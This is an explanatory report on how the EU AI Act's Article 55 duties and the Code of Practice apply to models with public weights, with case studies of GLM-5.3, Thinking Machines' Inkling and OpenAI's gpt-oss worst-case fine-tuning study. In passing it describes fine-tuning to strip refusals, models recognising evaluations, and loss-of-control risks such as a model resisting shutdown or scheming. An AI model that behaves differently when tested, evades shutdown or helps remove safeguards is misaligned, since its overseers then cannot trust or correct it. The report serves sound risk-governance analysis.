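# How EU systemic-risk duties apply to AI models whose weights are public

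## What does EU law ask of the most capable AI models, and what changes when weights are public?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products that people use. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own software. The most capable of these models are subject to extra duties because a fault or misuse could cause harm across the Union. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based, and whether it sells the model or gives it away.

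Training a model produces a very long list of numbers called its weights. (The Act also uses the broader term "parameters".) Training software adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text until the model predicts that text well. The weights then stay fixed, and running the model means passing an input through them. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without anyone's help, and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data. Providers routinely fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else who has the weights can fine-tune it again to answer them.

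Most people use a large model through its provider's servers. The weights stay on the provider's machines, the user sends a request over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and return the answer. Other software can do the same through an application programming interface, or API. The alternative is for the provider to publish the weights for download. Anyone can then copy them and run the model on a machine of their own, or on one they rent. A model published in this way is an open-weight model, whether or not the provider also releases the training data and code. Both routes bring a model under the Act: the European Commission, explaining its guidelines for providers, counts a first download in the EU as placing on the market, just like first access through an API. (The guidelines do not bind anyone, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority,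 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.)

### How a model comes under the strictest duties

The extra duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. There must also be a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that impact must be able to spread at scale. Because models are compared with the most advanced ones of the day, the standard rises as the technology improves.

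In practice, whether a model falls under these duties depends largely on how much computation was used to train it. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight per token of training text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Meta published those weights in July 2024, so at least one open-weight model exceeded the threshold a year before the duties began to apply.

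Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the two weeks can begin before training ends, and long before anyone decides whether to publish the weights. With the notification, the provider may contest the classification by showing that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If not, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

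A model below the threshold can also enter the category. The Commission may designate one, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are on a par with those of the leading models. It may also designate a model if it discovers that the provider failed to give a required notification. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons, and again six months after any refusal. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, and it can amend the compute threshold as the state of the art changes.

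Neither article distinguishes between a model that stays on its provider's servers and one that anyone can download. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but under Article 53, in the European Commission's text, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets out the extra duties under four letters; Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces them together with recitals 114 and 115, which explain their purpose. (Recitals create no duties of their own, though courts use them to interpret the articles.)

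Under letter (a), the provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm or get round its safeguards. Recital 114 calls for the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", with internal or independent external testers as appropriate.

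Letter (b), the broadest, requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. The article does not limit "use" to use by the provider or its own customers. Recital 114 adds that providers should do this continuously, with monitoring after the model reaches the market and measures "along the entire model's lifecycle".

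Letter (c) covers serious incidents, meaning events that lead to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to grave disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of fundamental-rights law. The provider must track and document them, and report the relevant information without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The report must cover both the event and "possible corrective measures". Recital 115 applies this to incidents caused by the development or use of the model, and again does not specify whose use.

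Finally, letter (d) requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 115* lists risks that providers should consider, including accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, theft, and the circumvention of safety measures. It includes securing the weights as one way to protect the model, and it calls for protection throughout the model's lifecycle "if appropriate", a qualification relevant to providers that intend to publish the weights.

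### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how a provider should do all this. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote with input from companies, researchers and civil society, and which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every general-purpose model. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (hereafter the Code), drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, concerns only models with systemic risk. It sets out ten commitments for signatories, the providers that have signed it. Each commitment cites Article 55(1) as a whole, not its individual points, so the comparison below matches commitments to duties by subject.

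| Duty in Article 55(1) | Commitments in the Code |
|---|---|
| (a) Evaluation | 3, systemic risk analysis, which includes model evaluations |
| (b) Risk assessment and mitigation | 1, a Safety and Security Framework; 2, risk identification; 3, risk analysis; 4, deciding whether risks are acceptable; 5, safety mitigations; 7, Model Reports; 8, allocation of responsibility within the company |
| (c) Incident reporting | 9, serious incident reporting |
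| (d) Cybersecurity | 6, security mitigations |
| All four | 10, additional documentation and transparency |

The commitments form a sequence. A signatory first adopts a Framework, a general document that describes how it manages systemic risk and its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then identifies the particular model's risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the steps. It justifies the outcome in a Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report. Monitoring, incident reports and updates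 continue for as long as the model is available, and some of them can require the signatory to repeat the whole assessment.

Much of the work comes before release, when every provider still has sole possession of its model. The rest depends on some continuing contact between the provider and the model in use. Samwald and colleagues' glossary defines "use" as use "by the Signatory or other actors", which includes strangers running downloaded copies.

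Signing the code has limited legal effect. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission also promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. But signing only commits a provider to follow the code, and Samwald and colleagues state that even following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Meeting a harmonised European standard, once one exists, will carry more legal weight, because it will give a provider a presumption of conformity with the duties the standard covers.

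Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign, and has no harmonised standard to follow, must show what Article 55(2) calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". It chooses its own methods and explains to the Commission why they are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them. The same four duties apply whether or not a provider signs, but a non-signatory has no agreed measure of compliance and must argue from the text of the Act.

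This matters for open-weight models because several of their best-known publishers have not signed the code. The Commission lists 21 signatories of the full code, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Those that have published weights for at least some of their models include Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and xAI. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all published the weights of large models but are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, though it later signed a separate Commission code on marking AI-generated content.

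The list is a rough guide at best, because a company can sign, keep its most capable models on its own servers and publish only smaller ones below the threshold, as OpenAI and Google have done. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission reports that "most of the relevant providers have signed". That may well be true of providers overall, but it is less reassuring for open weights, because some of the largest publishers have not signed.

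### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the market from that date on. For the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including through fines. Article 111 of the Act gives providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, until 2 August 2027 to comply.

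The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed several parts of the Act, but the deadline for older general-purpose models remains August 2027. The extra time described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* is for high-risk AI systems, a separate category with its own rules.

### What a provider gives up when it publishes weights

A provider that keeps its model on its own servers has four powers over it, all of which depend on every request passing through those servers.

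1. It can see use. It can log requests and answers, search them for signs of misuse, and reconstruct afterwards what a particular user did.
2. It can refuse users. It can ask who they are, block a request or close an account.
3. It can change the model. If testers discover a way round a safeguard, the provider can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user has the new version at once.
4. It can switch the model off, for one customer or for everyone.

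Once someone has downloaded the weights, the provider has none of these powers over that copy. It can publish a corrected version, but users don't have to install it. Removing the files from its website doesn't disable existing copies. If a licence forbids certain uses, the provider has a legal claim against offenders it can find, but it can't stop the model from running. The provider keeps all four powers over any service it runs itself, so a company that both publishes and hosts a model can still monitor part of its use.

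Responsibility for the model does not pass to people who download it. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes another provider's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

Public weights therefore raise a different problem for each of the four duties. Evaluation has to happen before release, on a model that others may go on to improve. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, finds that gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training. It also finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. It is therefore hard for a provider to measure in advance what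 others could make of its weights. For risk assessment and mitigation, the provider has to determine which safeguards will still work on computers it does not control, and keep its assessment current without being able to watch the model in use. For incident reporting, it needs a way to learn that a copy of its model played a part in an incident, and a corrective measure it could then offer. The cybersecurity duty exists largely to keep the weights from leaking or being stolen, so it is unclear how much of that duty remains once the provider has published them.

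## How does the Code treat the decision to publish weights?

The Code has no separate set of rules for open-weight models. It neither forbids nor encourages publishing weights, and signatories that publish them must still assess risk. When a signatory assesses a model, it must consider how it plans to release the model, what the model can do, and who is likely to use it. If one signatory plans to host a model and another plans to publish the weights of an identical one, they can therefore reach opposite decisions while both following the Code.

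### Release as a source of risk

The Code uses the term "systemic risk source" for anything that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. Appendix 1.3 lists potential sources in three groups: the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), and its affordances and circumstances, such as the tools it can use and the way the provider makes it available. The third group includes "release and distribution strategies" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". These two are closely linked for an open-weight model, because publishing the weights lets anyone try to remove the guardrails for as long as they like. The danger depends on how easily the guardrails can be removed and what the model can do without them.

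The signatory has to work out whether each factor on the list matters for its own model. A factor's inclusion does not count against a model, and the same appendix lists features that providers advertise, such as the ability to use tools, the ability to handle images and audio, and the number of business users.

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of systemic risks, which repeat the Act's definition, and six contributing ones. Public weights plausibly strengthen several of the six: a risk may grow with a model's reach, let a few people do disproportionate harm, or develop faster than anyone can respond. Another contributing characteristic, "difficult or impossible to reverse", describes harm that has already happened, such as an epidemic, not the release of a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same words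 for the release itself. The paper is right that nobody can undo a release, but under the Code this matters because a publisher that has misjudged a risk has few ways to correct the mistake.

Whatever its release plan, every signatory starts with four "specified" risks that it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The plan affects the next step, in which the signatory writes scenarios for each risk and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. A scenario for a hosted model might begin with a user who gets past a refusal through prompting, while one for a published model might begin with a group that removes the refusals by fine-tuning and passes the result on. Recital (b) extends the assessment, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, to the software that people may build around the model and the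 computing power they may give it. A company that publishes its model has to predict these choices, much of which it would make itself if it hosted the model.

### From risk tiers to a decision

In the central step, which the Code calls the acceptance determination, the signatory decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to set the criteria for this decision in its Framework. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, except for the four specified risks. The Framework also describes the mitigations that each tier would require.

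The Code does not fix the tiers or define "acceptable". CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but that choosing it in advance stops them from adjusting it to suit a particular launch. However, a signatory can still relax its criteria before publishing a model by revising its Framework, as long as it records what it changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

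The signatory then applies the criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, with a safety margin. Samwald and colleagues name three kinds of uncertainty that the margin must take into account:

- The sources of risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not draw out everything the model could do.
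- The mitigations may fail, because someone circumvents, deactivates or subverts them.

The Code's safety margin must allow for capability gains after assessment, capabilities missed in testing, and safeguard failures, and publishing the weights makes all three harder to deal with. Other people can improve the model without telling its provider, and some may be better at it than the provider's own testers. They can also disable a safeguard instead of having to get around it. The Code gives no figure for the margin, which need only be "appropriate" to the risk, but a signatory would have trouble justifying the same margin for a downloadable model as for a hosted service.

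Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, supplying or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable" before proceeding. It can keep the model off the market, restrict its supply (for instance through the licence), or withdraw or recall it. It must also add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

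The Code does not define "soon". This matters less for a hosted model, because the provider can repeat the assessment every few months and act on the result. Published weights, however, remain usable for years while fine-tuning methods improve. A publisher that looks only a few months ahead may satisfy the wording of Measure 4.2 and still release a model it would later judge unacceptable.

### The same model, hosted and published

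An example with invented figures shows how the decision can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a signatory tests cyber capability with tasks that require turning software flaws into working attacks. Under its Framework, a model is in a high tier if it solves at least 40% of the tasks with its refusals removed. The signatory accepts a model in that tier only if mitigations keep an attacker's success rate below 40%, including a safety margin of ten percentage points. The new model solves 60%, so it is in the high tier however the signatory releases it.

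| | Hosted | Published for download |
|---|---|---|
| Score with refusals removed | 60% | 60% |
| Score an attacker can reach despite the mitigations | 15% | 60% |
| Safety margin | 10 points | 10 points |
| Result to compare with the limit of 40% | 25% | 70% |
| Decision | Proceed | Do not proceed |

The hosted model passes because attackers have to get past its refusals, filters on requests and answers, and a team that closes suspicious accounts. Only the refusals remain when the weights are published, and fine-tuning can remove them, so the testers have to assume the full 60%.

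The provider can now either host the model or reduce its underlying capability, for instance by leaving material on attacks out of the training data. If the model scored 25% with its refusals removed, the result would be 35% even for a download, and the provider could publish it. Measure 5.1 likewise requires safety mitigations to withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A filter on the provider's servers can therefore be an adequate mitigation for a hosted model but has no effect on a downloaded copy.

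Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must explain in detail in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, how it made the decision, and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. For a published model, these might include an easier method of removing refusals, or a fine-tuned copy that exceeds the provider's own test results. If one of the stated conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report.

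### Staged release

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include widening access to a model in stages, as an alternative to hosting it permanently or publishing its weights on the first day. Under Measure 5.1, a signatory may limit API access to vetted users, expand access as monitoring shows how people use the model, or begin by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download". The examples are optional, and the Code does not require staged access to end with public weights.

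Releasing a model in stages does not postpone the Act's duties. Since API access already counts as placing a model on the market, the signatory must complete a full assessment before the first stage. Whether it needs another before publishing the weights is less clear. Measure 7.6 calls for an updated Model Report, based on a full assessment, when a model's affordances or use "will change materially", and letting anyone download and alter the model is surely such a change. But the measure explicitly requires the update to come first only where the provider deliberately changes "a model", and a publisher could argue that only the means of access has changed. Still, the rule in Measure 4.2 covers making the model available as well as building it, so an assessment of hosted access would be a weak basis for deciding to publish the weights.

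A delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time, for example if defenders repair the weaknesses the model can find, or if the provider learns enough to change the model or its plans. The best-documented recent case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) launched on 14 August 2026.

Z.AI built GLM-5.3 by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% in the same comparison. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find flaws, but that its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company had intended.

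Z.AI therefore held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners had access in controlled environments during this period. According to 杨 (2026), in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3*, the purpose was to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence. The same report adds that every subscriber to Z.AI's coding service could use the model from launch day. The partners may have had access before launch, but the two-week delay withheld only the weights from the general public.

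Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under a licence that allows people to run, fine-tune and sell the model. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), only organisations with an annual turnover above $10 billion must pass a security review, and only if they want to offer the model to others as a service. This condition can influence a large cloud company, but it does not apply to a small group of attackers. Axios reported that Z.AI acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the published model. The model card's counter shows about 410,000 downloads in one month.

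By the Code's standards, Z.AI used a recognised mitigation but committed to the release too early. It announced at launch that the weights would follow in two weeks, before it had finished the safety evaluation. Measure 4.2 requires the evaluation to determine whether the release goes ahead. It is also unclear how much the strengthening achieved, because the card published with the weights gives the same ExploitBench and CyberGym scores reported at launch. Z.AI is not on the European Commission's list of signatories, so the Code does not bind it. But if GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk and is on the EU market, Z.AI still has to show adequate mitigation under Article 55, and a delay with a preset end date would be weak evidence of that.

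Two weeks before that launch, the American company Thinking Machines Lab had proposed a more conditional form of staging. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, argues that the safety of a release depends both on the model and on the "ecosystem" it enters, meaning chiefly how well prepared the defenders are. At each step, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The proposal gives each stage a purpose:

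- Early API access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.
- Hosted fine-tuning lets vetted defenders adapt the model while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can still monitor use and revoke access.
- Access to the model's inner workings lets vetted safety researchers study how it fails.
- Monitored public access reveals patterns of misuse while the provider can still respond.

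These stages need not end in publication, and a model that the company holds back today may become safe to publish later, once defences improve. This is close to the logic of Measure 4.2, but the proposal leaves out the part the Code insists on. Thinking Machines list as open questions what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should cause a pause, and how to measure the readiness of defenders. A signatory would need answers to at least the first two in its Framework before it could apply Measure 4.1. (Thinking Machines Lab is not a signatory either.)

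The company had recently published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and its post explains how it decided to do so. The company ran internal tests and gave four outside organisations early access. As a form of worst-case evaluation, it also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available.

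The Code gives comparisons with other models a limited role. A signatory may consider other models on the market when it estimates risk. But to claim the lighter treatment that the Code gives to "similarly safe or safer" models, it must compare its model with a reference model that either was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or has passed a full assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The signatory must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. The earlier release of an equally dangerous model is not enough by itself. Such comparisons also call for caution because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a series of releases that each add a little risk can add up to a large increase that no single assessment shows.

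### Lower thresholds for open weights

Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, which wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already written a more general framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. The open-weight framework adapts it to cases where the developer loses control of the weights. Its central recommendation is that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

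The argument uses four factors. The first is the deployment environment, which is less predictable once anyone can run the model anywhere. The second is the range of possible attackers, which widens. Attackers can also help one another, since a professional team can remove the safeguards and circulate a version that an ordinary user can download. The third is the model's enabling capability, meaning whatever a well-resourced group could extract from it by fine-tuning rather than what it does as released. The fourth is society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb, so the same model may be too dangerous to publish in one year and acceptable in another.

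The framework does not specify how much lower the threshold should be, and calls for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. A signatory to the Code would have to turn this judgement into measurable tiers and avoid counting the same danger twice. If a provider has tested its model with the refusals removed, it has already accounted for the loss of that safeguard, and lowering the threshold for the same reason would exaggerate the risk. The provider could still lower the threshold because there are more attackers, or because it cannot predict where people will run the model.

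Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones, which correspond fairly closely to the outcomes that the Code allows.

| Zone | Decision in the framework | Nearest equivalent in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full open-weight release, if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions | The signatory finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin, and proceeds (Measures 4.1 and 4.2) |
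| Yellow | Restricted or staged release, such as access for vetted researchers or hosting while the developer evaluates publication | Staged access as a safety mitigation (Measure 5.1) or restricted supply (Measure 4.2) |
| Red | No release until the developer has evaluated the model again | The signatory does not make the model available (Measure 4.2) |

The rules for open-weight models differ most from those for hosted models in the yellow zone. In the general framework, a developer manages a yellow-zone model by checking who its users are, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing deployment. These measures no longer work once the weights are public, so the developer has to restrict the model's release or find mitigations that still work after people download it. CFG, a European think tank, has similarly proposed stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights possibly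 available only to verified users.

The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't assign the model to a zone. Full publication belongs in the green zone, so the most useful missing detail is what persuaded Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, that a maliciously fine-tuned GLM-5.3 would still pose an acceptable risk.

### Loss of control

The framework and the Code differ most clearly on which risks to examine. The framework covers misuse and accidents from open weights, but deliberately leaves out loss of control and what it calls systemic risks. Tse and colleagues cite a lack of solid evidence that publishing weights makes these risks any worse than keeping a model proprietary, and promise to add them if such evidence appears.

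The omission is narrower than it sounds because the framework does not use "systemic" in the Act's sense. It treats systemic risks as separate from misuse, while under the Act a cyber-attack or biological attack made possible by a model can itself be a systemic risk. The framework also keeps the general framework's red lines, which include loss of control, so a model that crossed one would still have its release suspended.

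Even so, a signatory could not omit loss of control, because it is one of the four specified risks that the Code requires every signatory to identify and analyse, however it plans to release its model. The framework measures the risk that publication adds, whereas the Code requires signatories to assess the total risk. A model that might resist being shut down is dangerous even on its provider's servers, so finding that publication makes no difference would not make the risk acceptable.

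There is also reason to think that publication affects the risk of loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A provider that publishes weights can no longer modify or shut down the copies other people hold. Strangers might also fine-tune away the training that made the model cooperative. However, publishing weights does not make a model more inclined to evade control, and it allows many more researchers to look for such tendencies. There is little direct evidence either way. Recital (g) of the Code invokes the precautionary principle where data are too poor for a complete assessment, and under that principle missing evidence does not justify leaving a risk out. At least one publisher of open weights, Thinking Machines Lab, had an independent organisation, Apollo Research, test its model Inkling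 for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated before releasing it.

### Do the benefits of openness count?

The Code lists release strategy as a source of risk but has no matching list of the benefits of open weights, which can be large. Tse and colleagues mention independent scrutiny of models, research that needs direct access to weights, use in places where data must not leave the premises, adaptation to neglected languages, and less concentration of power in a few companies. A hosted model provides few of these to the same degree. A supporter of open weights could therefore object that if a provider has to justify the risk of publication and gets no credit for the benefits, the procedure will favour closed models even without a rule against open ones.

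Under the principle of proportionality in recital (c) of the Code, the depth of assessment and the detail of documentation and reporting should match the systemic risk a model poses. An open-weight model that is much less capable than the leading models should therefore need less effort than they do. Under this recital, a publisher can't offset a serious risk with a large benefit, because proportionality depends on risk alone.

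Appendix 1.3.3 lists the offence-defence balance among the sources of risk, along with the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. If publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers, the estimated risk is lower, which can change the decision on whether to publish. There is evidence that open-weight models help defenders. According to Axios, Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated high or critical. Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

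The evidence on attackers is harder to interpret. Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* responds by citing a joint American and British government evaluation of another open-weight model, Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. This is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.AI's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

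The Code also accommodates some other benefits. Recital (f) encourages methods that remove a danger while keeping useful abilities, such as reducing biological risk without unduly weakening medical research. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators access to their models, which they can do by publishing the weights. But competition, privacy and support for neglected languages do not make an attack less likely or less severe, and the acceptance determination has no step for weighing them. A signatory can consider them only when deciding what level of risk is acceptable, and it must justify that decision to the AI Office.

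The objection is partly right, although the alternative also has problems. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours a tiered approach to release, observes that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown that the conditions for a safe release exist. A provider that relies on the benefits to defenders also has to show that those benefits depend on public weights. Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness while the provider can still revoke access. In the Hugging Face investigation, however, the defenders needed a model that no outside company could stop them from using.

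## How can a provider test what others could make of the weights?

Whether a signatory may publish a model's weights depends on how much harm other people could do with them. The provider has to estimate this before publishing them. It can't test the versions other people will make later, but it can make and test similar ones itself.

### Which versions to test

A company's published safety tests usually cover the model it is about to release, with its refusals in place. For risk assessment, the glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines "model" more broadly, as every version that contributes to the systemic risk. This includes the most advanced versions, those in wide use, and counterparts of the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A signatory that tests only the version with refusals has therefore tested only some of the versions the definition covers.

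Appendix 3.2 sets the standard for "model elicitation", the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques, and the appendix lists fine-tuning as an example. They must at least match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also test the model with the kinds of tools and surrounding software that they plan for it, or that people already use with similar models.

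This provision requires a much harder test from a provider that intends to publish the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

The signatory writes its own scenarios, and these determine how skilled an attacker its tests must match. Testing a scenario about a well-funded group takes much more fine-tuning than testing one about a lone amateur. The Code quantifies an attacker's resources only in its security provisions, which describe a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That description concerns people trying to steal weights, but it is also a reasonable starting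 point for modelling people who can download them.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether safety mitigations work under adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and to test most thoroughly the mitigations on which the release decision depends. A publisher that assumes others will soon remove the model's refusals has little need to measure how long they last. But if it argues that the model is safe because it lacks knowledge of certain parts of biology, it has to test whether someone else could train that knowledge into the model.

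Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Appendix 3.5 normally requires independent outside evaluators to run tests as well. In its Model Report, the signatory must then compare the risk with its mitigations in place to the risk when the model's capabilities are fully elicited. For downloadable weights, the AI Office should focus mainly on the fully elicited model.

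The EU's principle of proportionality also limits the burden that regulators can place on companies. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that researchers document both the effectiveness and the burden of their evaluations, so that regulators can identify less burdensome tests that are "equally effective". A quick test of the released version would not qualify as a substitute for a fine-tuning test, because it shows how often the model refuses but not what it could do if it didn't.

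### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI ran the first large test of this kind before it published the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Both are below the Act's compute threshold, so the Code did not require the study, but it is a useful example of what Appendix 3.2 describes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of the modifications a malicious party could feasibly make.

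Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the experiment. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions of the larger model that no longer refused and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third area of severe risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to a dangerous level there. Their imagined attacker had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. (An attacker who could do that would have little need of gpt-oss.)

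OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The team compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model the company had judged below High. For biology, it also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

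| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of fine-tuning | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; similar on average in tests with the nonprofit SecureBio | No better than o3 on any test |
| Compared with open-weight models | Generally the most capable after fine-tuning, though on most tests another model came close to the released version | No comparison |

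Even after fine-tuning, the model fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. No model succeeded without hints in the simulated computer networks that the team used for its hardest cyber tests. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

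A test like this can reveal only the capabilities that testers draw out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try to restore hazardous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the release added little.

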